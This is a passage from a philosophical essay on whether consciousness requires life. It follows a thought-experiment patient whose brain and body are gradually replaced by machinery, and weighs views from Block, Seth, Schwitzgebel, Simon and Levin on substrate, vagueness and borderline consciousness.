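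Godfrey-Smith objects that mixing electrical and chemical signals may simply be good design. A brain that used only chemical signals would be slow, and one with only electrical connections would be fast but might struggle to rewire itself through experience. This would explain why brains use both, but not why the mixture should feel like anything. Block's distinction has a similar difficulty. SelfAwarePatterns reports his argument that if we keep looking for smaller mechanisms, we eventually reach something that isn't computation. But the same is true of a silicon chip, so Block needs a reason to think that the bottom layer matters in brains and that a chip's would not be enough.

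Pelczar contrasts Block with Rosa Cao, who thinks biology matters because only biological material can do certain jobs. Block thinks biology contributes something beyond the jobs it does. In Klatzmann and Doerig's terms, Cao's view is Type B and Block's, on this reading, is Type A.

Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru hold a view closer to Cao's. They accept that the brain computes, but say it does so in a special way. As Chandaria and colleagues describe this view, engineers design a digital computer so that a programmer can ignore the individual transistors. In a brain, processes at every scale, from the channels in a cell membrane to rhythms across the whole brain, affect one another, and the need to save energy links them. The brain also computes with continuous quantities, such as flows of ions. Its algorithm therefore cannot be separated from the material that carries it out.

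Milinkovic and Aru do not limit consciousness to carbon-based life, and say that other materials might support it if they computed the way biological systems do. On their view, as on Block's, a living body with an ordinary digital controller would presumably not be enough, because the controller itself would need to compute in that way. It is less clear whether the controller would also have to metabolise, since energy could shape how a device computes even if the device did not rebuild itself.

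An example in Seth's article suggests that it would not. In the 1990s the engineer Adrian Thompson used a process modelled on natural selection to configure computer chips for various tasks. Some configurations worked only because of where their components lay relative to the chip's power supply. Others depended on the temperature of the room, and he tried to remove this dependence by evolving them in fridges set at different temperatures. The chips' function was hard to separate from their material, yet they were not alive. A control centre that surgeons had evolved in this way might satisfy much of what Milinkovic and Aru require.

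Milinkovic and Aru's central claim can be tested to some extent. Seth describes recent measures of whether large-scale facts about a system predict its large-scale behaviour as well as the underlying details do. In a properly working computer, they do. If the same were largely true of brains in the respects that matter for experience, Milinkovic and Aru would lose their main reason for thinking that brains compute differently.

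### Schwitzgebel's two flavours

In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) sorts these views into two "flavours" by what they imply a computer could do. According to Flavour One, consciousness needs some broad ability that familiar kinds of computer will never have, because they lack metabolism or something else that living things possess. According to Flavour Two, a computer could have all the broad abilities of a conscious animal and still not be conscious, because it lacks some underlying fine-grained process.

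Schwitzgebel thinks that anyone who holds Flavour One must prove that a certain ability is necessary for consciousness and that ordinary computers could not realistically achieve it. The leading scientific candidates for this ability, such as monitoring one's own mental states or combining a lot of information, look like things computers could do. If frogs are conscious, Flavour One also implies that no ordinary computer could ever match a frog's abilities. He grants that computers are still not very good at navigating a complicated world, but he sees no argument that they never will be.

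Supporters of Flavour One, like those of Type B, have to deny that surgeons could produce Henrietta. Anyone who thinks she exists at stage 3 and feels nothing has to hold Flavour Two.

Schwitzgebel argues against Flavour Two on the grounds that intelligent aliens have probably evolved in many places, out of many different materials. It would be a strange coincidence if we were among the few that were conscious while the rest, just as sophisticated, felt nothing. Once we allow some variety of materials, he thinks, the burden of proof is on anyone who wants to exclude silicon. This is a good argument against someone who insists on human biochemistry, but it is weaker against Thompson or Seth, because evolved aliens would presumably take in energy and maintain themselves, whatever their chemistry. A philosopher could accept that all of them are conscious and still deny that the android is.

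Schwitzgebel also objects that Flavour Two gives consciousness no important psychological role. Henrietta at stage 3 learns, makes plans and gets on with her brother as well as she ever did, so if she has no experiences, experience was apparently not needed for any of this. But experience could have played that role in her living brain even if something else plays it now, just as replacing a horse with an electric motor doesn't show that the horse did nothing. Supporters of Flavour Two would still have to explain why experience is one means of producing these abilities rather than part of the abilities themselves, which Henrietta keeps.

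Schwitzgebel reads Searle as Flavour Two, Godfrey-Smith as Flavour One and Block as exploring both, but warns that there is often some ambiguity. Godfrey-Smith is harder to place than this suggests. In 2016 he allowed that a robot could really learn and perceive in a broad sense, and located the important differences in fine detail, which sounds like Flavour Two. He would probably reply that the details change how the system learns and behaves. But a difference in how a brain processes information can be too fine to show up in its broad abilities. Milinkovic and Aru's view raises the same problem. It belongs with Type B, but it would count as Flavour Two if a digital machine could match our broad abilities without processing information as a brain does.

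### A controller with a real body to look after

A functionalist can use several of these accounts to argue that Henrietta has a mind. If experience comes from regulating a body that might die, she meets the condition, because her control centre regulates such a body. It responds to her real thirst and injuries, and she will die if it makes a serious mistake. The functionalist can then ask why it should matter that the control centre does not also rebuild itself.

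Regulating living things is not enough for a mind, since the computer that runs a greenhouse does that without feeling thirst. Functionalists agree, because such a computer has nothing like the organisation of a brain. Their example has to be a system with that organisation, and it also needs a living body to satisfy their opponents.

Pelczar describes a case in which surgeons remove a person's brain and connect the nerves of the living body by radio to a computer that runs an enormous set of spreadsheets. The computer finds the current state of the sense organs in one column, then reads across to find what the muscles should do and which spreadsheet to open next. The spreadsheets are so complete that the body behaves exactly as its owner would have, though they would need more resources than the physical universe contains. The example goes back to Block, and most functionalists say that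 the result has no mind, because looking up answers is not thinking. Pelczar disagrees and argues that a system with the right inputs and outputs has a mind whatever happens in between.

The spreadsheet patient has a living, perishable body, so if those functionalists are right, a body with something at stake does not turn every controller into a mind. Henrietta is a better candidate only because her electronics keep the organisation of her brain. A functionalist who accepts this has no reason of his own to care about the body. As Seth observes, if computation is enough for consciousness, a virtual body should do as well as a real one. The functionalist can still use the objection to show that Henrietta meets some of his opponents' conditions, without believing that those conditions matter.

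The cyborg argument works best against accounts that speak of the whole organism. Thompson, Fuchs and Bennett would need a further reason to exclude Henrietta, since she is precarious in the way they describe. The argument has no force against Block, or against Milinkovic and Aru, because none of them objected to the electronics for lacking a body. It works only partly against Seth, because even if the electronics ran on sugar from Henrietta's blood and so would stop if she died, they would still not produce themselves.

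Chandaria and colleagues, including Seth himself, put the general functionalist objection more simply. Self-maintenance may be a feature of consciousness as it happened to evolve on Earth, but not of consciousness in general. All the clear examples of conscious beings are alive, but they also all descend from the same ancestors, so we cannot tell from them which of their shared features are necessary for consciousness.

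Stage 4 makes Seth's position harder to hold. The control centre now mostly regulates machinery, such as a pump, a filter and a battery. If the sensors in these devices send the same signals as the old organs did, the control centre makes the same predictions and corrections, and it still does at stage 5. Seth therefore cannot use regulation to distinguish Henrietta from the android, because the android regulates itself too. He could distinguish them by requiring self-production, but if he requires it of the part that makes the predictions, he excludes Henrietta as early as stage 3.

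Long holds that she has a mind at stage 3 and that the android has none. A philosopher who agrees has to require the body, but not the control centre, to produce itself. Thompson's account comes closest to allowing this. It explains why food and injury matter to her at stage 3, and why they matter less as the surgeons replace the organs that need feeding. It does not explain why her headache should depend on whether her liver is still making new cells.

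## Sharp line or gradual change, 2017 to 2026

Long thinks that Henrietta can have a headache at stage 3 and that the android at stage 5 cannot. He does not say what happens in between. Her headache might stop at a single operation, or it might be indeterminate over several operations whether she still has one. Lycan's challenge to name the fatal operation is awkward for Long in either case, but it proves less than it seems to.

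### A hundred operations

Suppose the surgeons leave her electronics alone and divide the rest of her body into 100 organs and tissues, which they replace one at a time. She is at stage 3 before the first operation and at stage 5 after the last. Someone who cannot name a fatal operation might reason like this:

- After 0 replacements, Henrietta has experiences.
- If she has experiences after *n* replacements, she still has them after *n* + 1.
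- So she has experiences after 100 replacements.

The middle premise is attractive because it is hard to believe that a single kidney or patch of skin could determine whether something has experiences. But this reasoning is unreliable, because replacing "has experiences" with "is a living organism" would let it prove that an android that relies on technicians for power and spare parts is an organism, which is false.

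If the change is gradual, Henrietta might clearly be an organism up to 60 replacements, clearly not be one from 90 onwards, and be a borderline case in between. No single operation would turn her from a clear organism into a clear non-organism. Some logicians describe such cases by giving statements a degree of truth from 0 to 1. If each operation lowers the truth of "Henrietta is an organism" by 0.01, then the middle premise is 0.99 true of every operation. After 100 operations the losses add up to 1, and the statement has gone from wholly true to wholly false.

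The change might instead happen suddenly, at a point nobody can find. If we had no idea where it was, we should give each of the hundred operations a 1 per cent chance of being the fatal one. We could then be 99 per cent confident that any operation Lycan picked was harmless, while still being certain that one of them was fatal.

So Long does not have to name the operation that ends Henrietta's experience. (Treating the steps as equal is a simplification, since losing a liver matters more than losing a patch of skin.) But the comparison with baldness does not show that her experience ends at all. Everyone agrees that baldness is about hair, so nobody asks why losing thousands of hairs should make a man bald. Long and Lycan disagree about whether Henrietta's organs have anything to do with her headache, so Lycan can still ask why they should matter.

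### Four claims that conflict

The borderline cases cause a further problem for Long if he thinks that Henrietta's experience lasts exactly as long as her life:

1. At every point between stage 3 and stage 5, Henrietta has experiences if and only if she is a living organism.
2. At some of these points it is indeterminate whether she is a living organism, meaning that there is no fact that would settle it.
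3. So at those points it is indeterminate whether she has experiences.
4. It is never indeterminate whether someone has experiences.

Claim 3 follows from claims 1 and 2 and contradicts claim 4, so at least one of claims 1, 2 and 4 is false.

Claim 1 is stronger than the life-is-necessary thesis, which says only that she has no experiences unless she is alive. That thesis allows her experience to end abruptly at the fortieth operation, while she is still plainly an organism. But her mind would then have to end for some reason other than her ceasing to be alive, and Long offers no other reason.

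Functionalists reject claim 1 because they think her experience continues to stage 5. Philosophers who think experience requires living neurons also reject it, because on their view she has no experiences at stage 3 even if she is an organism. Some philosophers believe that every vague word has an exact boundary we cannot discover, and if they are right, claim 2 is false. Long can hardly reject claim 2 on other grounds, because he counts anything with enough of the usual features of life as alive, and "enough" is vague.

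Long's remaining option is to reject claim 4. Simon defended that claim in *Vagueness and Zombies* (2017), and Schwitzgebel argues against it in *Borderline consciousness* (2023).

### Simon's argument that experience has no borderline cases

Simon compares consciousness to a light, which may be bright or dim but is on if it gives off any light at all. An experience may likewise be faint or dreamlike, but at any moment a creature either has some experience or has none. Simon allows that other words for experience are vague. It may be indeterminate whether a sensation is a pain or a tickle, but whoever has it is having an experience.

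His argument begins with a principle about vague words. If something is a borderline case of a word, there is a description of it that shows a competent speaker why, and doesn't just call it borderline. For example, in a roomful of ordinary-sized European men, Al's height of 5 feet 10 inches shows why he is a borderline case of "tall".

Simon then considers philosophical zombies, which are creatures physically identical to conscious people but without any experience. He assumes that we can conceive of zombies, whether or not they could exist. If we can, then any physical description of a creature, however detailed, leaves open the possibility that the creature has no experience at all, so no physical description can show that a creature is a borderline case of having experience.

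Suppose a doctor learns that 75 of Henrietta's 100 organs and tissues are artificial and that the rest barely support one another. These facts explain to the doctor why Henrietta is a borderline organism, but not why she would be a borderline case of a conscious being, because the doctor can consistently suppose that she feels everything she used to feel, or nothing. Simon makes much the same point about a series of brains whose neurons are spaced further and further apart, with small devices that let them communicate.

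Descriptions of experience do no better, in Simon's view. The philosopher Michael Tye imagines someone who listens to quieter and quieter sounds until she is unsure whether she heard anything. Simon answers that she may still have stopped hearing them at an exact moment, even if she could not tell when.

If Simon is right, Henrietta's experience cannot last exactly as long as her life, because life has borderline cases and experience has none. Many materialist theories face a similar problem, because they explain consciousness in vague terms and so could be only approximately correct. He allows one exception, Russellian monism, which holds that consciousness depends on an inner nature of matter that physics does not describe. If we understood that nature, we might discover borderline cases of consciousness that we cannot recognise now.

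### Schwitzgebel's argument that it does

Schwitzgebel starts with four possibilities: nothing is conscious, everything is conscious, there is a sharp line between conscious and non-conscious things, or some cases are borderline. He thinks anyone with a broadly scientific view of consciousness should accept borderline cases. Most scientific theories base consciousness on something that comes in degrees, such as how widely the brain shares a piece of information, and nothing in them suggests an exact amount at which consciousness begins.

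A defender of the sharp line might compare the start of consciousness to freezing, since water cools gradually but freezes abruptly. Schwitzgebel replies that much else changes when water freezes; for instance, you can rest a coin on ice. If consciousness began like that, we would expect memory, attention and behaviour to change at the same time, but the evidence from sleep, anaesthesia and other animals does not suggest that they always do. If nothing else has to change when consciousness begins, consciousness seems to make hardly any difference to what anyone does.

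A sharp line could also separate no experience from a tiny amount, just as one separates having no money from having a penny. For example, someone's visual field might shrink to a grey dot, which then disappears. Schwitzgebel doubts that any creature with complicated senses has experience that simple.

Both objections are stronger in Henrietta's case, because by stipulation her behaviour never changes. But a gradual loss through a borderline region is no easier to believe in than a sudden one, since it wouldn't affect what she says or does either. Long can therefore use Schwitzgebel's argument to describe the loss coherently, but the argument gives no reason to think that the loss happens.

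Most of the theories that Schwitzgebel discusses also imply that nothing relevant to consciousness happens to Henrietta after stage 3. They base consciousness on how a system processes information, and her electronics process it the same way throughout. Schwitzgebel expects borderline cases wherever tiny steps connect something conscious with something that is not, but a functionalist denies that Henrietta's operations form such a series.

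His answer to people who cannot imagine borderline experience is more useful to Long. They want to know what it would be like, but if it is indeterminate whether it is like anything, there is nothing definite to imagine. Similarly, someone looking through a filter that showed only clearly bald people would never see a borderline case of baldness, because the filter would hide them.

Schwitzgebel adds that Simon's argument shows at most that our concept of consciousness is limited. In 1500, people might have thought that gold came in degrees and that life did not, when the truth is closer to the reverse, yet they used both words successfully. Simon partly concedes this. He takes seriously the possibility that "conscious" has always been vague without anyone noticing, and discusses viruses, which people in 1750 would not have recognised as borderline cases of life. This makes claim 4 hard to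 rely on as an objection to Long, because if people could be wrong for centuries about whether life has borderline cases, we may also be wrong to be confident that experience has none.

David Papineau suggests a different kind of indeterminacy, which Schwitzgebel also discusses. Suppose the Inuit had a word for whale oil, and then traders brought a petroleum product that looked and worked just like it. The word's earlier use may not settle whether it applies to the new product. Likewise, perhaps the use of "conscious" never settled whether the word refers to a state of living neurons or to the function those states perform. In ordinary people the two always occur together, but in Henrietta one occurs without the other.

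If Papineau's suggestion is right, it is already indeterminate at stage 3 whether Henrietta is conscious, and replacing her liver does not settle the question. Schwitzgebel is less convinced that consciousness is indeterminate in this way, because he thinks the word "consciousness" refers to an obvious property that all experiences share. It is also hard to believe that the way people used a word before meeting anyone like Henrietta could make it indeterminate whether she has a headache.

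### Levin on hybrids

The biologist Michael Levin thinks it is a mistake to look for a line between living minds and machines. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022), he uses "cognition" broadly for the processing that connects perception with action, including memory and prediction. He argues that evolution never produced parents with no true cognition whose offspring suddenly had it, and that engineers can now build hybrids between almost any two kinds of thing. These could range from a human brain that drives assistive devices (95 per cent human, 5 per cent robotic) to a robot with some cultured human brain cells (5 per cent human, 95 per cent robotic). He argues that no percentage in this range would be a convincing place to draw the line.

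One of the views Levin criticizes closely resembles Long's. It holds that living things really care what happens to them, while software only behaves as if it cared. Levin asks whether fish, single cells, or the mitochondria inside those cells really care, and he takes the lack of agreement as evidence that there is no sharp distinction.

This is a good objection to anyone who claims to know exactly where caring begins. But the hundred operations show that a difference can be real without a sharp line. Day and night clearly differ, for example, even though nobody can say which minute of the evening ends the day. Long could treat the hybrids in the middle as borderline cases and still say that the woman at stage 3 cares about her brother and the android at stage 5 does not.

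Instead of a sharp line, Levin proposes an "axis of persuadability", which ranks systems by the most efficient way to change their behaviour. Changing what a clock does requires altering its parts. A thermostat needs only a new setting, a dog can learn from rewards, and a person may respond to an argument. Researchers determine a system's place on the axis by experiment, and neither its material nor its origin is a reliable guide.

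Henrietta's body becomes steadily less organic, but her cognition, as Levin measures it on this axis, stays the same. Her brother can talk her out of a bad investment with the same argument at stage 3 and at stage 5. So a gradual change in what a system is made of does not have to gradually change its cognition.

Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, restate the position and make its limits clearer. Following William James, they define intelligence as the capacity to reach a goal by different means. It comes in degrees, so a thermostat has a little and a piece of granite has none. Consciousness is only one of the 26 characteristics they list as associated with intelligence, and an agent, in their sense, doesn't have to be conscious or alive. They expect cyborgs and hybrots to fit neither of the familiar categories, living thing and machine, and they want ethics and law to stop relying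 on that division.

They say much less about experience. They believe that it emerges "at some point on the spectrum of intelligence" but have no clear view of why or how. This leaves room for the objection that a gradual change in bodies need not bring a gradual change in experience. Experience could be lost suddenly, just as steadily cooled water eventually turns to ice all at once, or not lost at all, just as repainting a car inch by inch does not affect its speed.

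In *The Multiple Realizability of Sentience in Living Systems and Beyond*, Rouleau and Levin (2023) come closer to claiming that experience itself is gradual. They suggest a "continuum of mindedness" running from reflexes to thoughtful action, and call the division between organism and machine prescientific. But they concede that, in principle, a system could produce the same functional results without sentience, the capacity for subjective experience. If so, Henrietta could keep every ability on Levin's scale and still stop feeling anything. Levin's work is a good reason to give up the sharp division between living minds and machines, but it leaves open whether the android feels pain.

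### Biological similarity as evidence

A person can also deny that life is necessary for a mind and still count it as evidence of one. Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) do this in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, which presents a model for estimating how likely it is that an AI system, an animal or a person is conscious. The model uses 206 nearly observable indicators as evidence for 20 more general features. How much each feature matters varies across 13 rival "stances" on consciousness. The model then averages the stances' results, giving more weight to the stances that experts find more plausible.

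One feature is biological similarity, or how closely a system's structure and organisation resemble those of living systems known to be associated with consciousness. One indicator of it is whether the system consists mainly of carbon-based molecules. Shiller and colleagues treat no single indicator as necessary or sufficient for consciousness. Meeting one only changes the probability that the system is conscious, by an amount that depends on the stance taken on consciousness. Biological neurons are strong evidence of consciousness on some theories but hardly matter on others.

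They do not apply the model to a cyborg, and Henrietta at stage 3 would be difficult to score. Most of her is carbon-based, but her control centre is not, and the description of biological similarity emphasises how a system processes information. Her behaviour gives the same evidence from stage 3 to stage 5, so any fall in the probability would have to come from the biological indicators.

If that probability fell from 70 per cent to 40, her headaches could still be agonising. The probability measures how likely she is to be in pain, not how severe the pain is, just as a 40 per cent chance of rain does not mean light rain. Giving a probability is also different from saying that her case is indeterminate, which would mean that even someone who knew everything about her could not say whether she was in pain. A reviewer of Tye's book *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* asks whether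 consciousness in earthworms is itself indeterminate or whether we just can't tell if they have it.

The model partly mixes doubt with degree. Shiller and colleagues note that some indicators come in degrees, such as how much a system varies its responses to the same stimulus. An expert's number may therefore reflect both how much of the property the system has and how sure the expert is. But the final figure is still the probability that the system is conscious, not a measure of how conscious it is.

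### Whether beliefs, desires and pains could end separately

Long's thesis covers beliefs and desires as well as sensations, and these might not all end at the same time. Schwitzgebel gives the example of your knowledge that Obama was president in 2010. You were probably not thinking about this until you read it, so it was a mental state without experience. Levin and Resnik similarly say that a mental representation need not involve consciousness.

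The android at stage 5 might therefore still know the birthday of Henrietta's brother, even if it feels nothing. It buys him a card in May and corrects anyone who gets the date wrong. If behaving this way is enough for belief, then belief does not require life, though pain may still require it.

Long would probably say that the android stores the date as a diary does. Unlike a diary, the android buys cards, but he could answer that it doesn't really act, because it has no purposes of its own. This answer relies on his claim that beliefs, like desires, belong to creatures with needs. The claim is fairly plausible for a belief that there is water in the jug, which matters to a thirsty person. It is less clear why knowing a date should depend on having a body with needs.

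Desires are harder to classify. If Henrietta wants to see her brother, she tends to arrange visits, and she misses him when he is away. An android without experience would arrange the visits but would not miss him. We normally use "want" for people who do both, so it may be indeterminate whether the android wants to see him, even if Simon is right that experience has no borderline cases.

Pain seems the least likely of the three to exist without experience, since most people would say that a pain nobody feels is not a pain. A philosopher could therefore hold that the android has beliefs, only partly has desires, and has no pains. But an android with beliefs would presumably believe it has a headache when it asks for an aspirin, and it would be as badly mistaken as Chalmers's woman at the basketball game. Long avoids this result by denying that the android believes anything.
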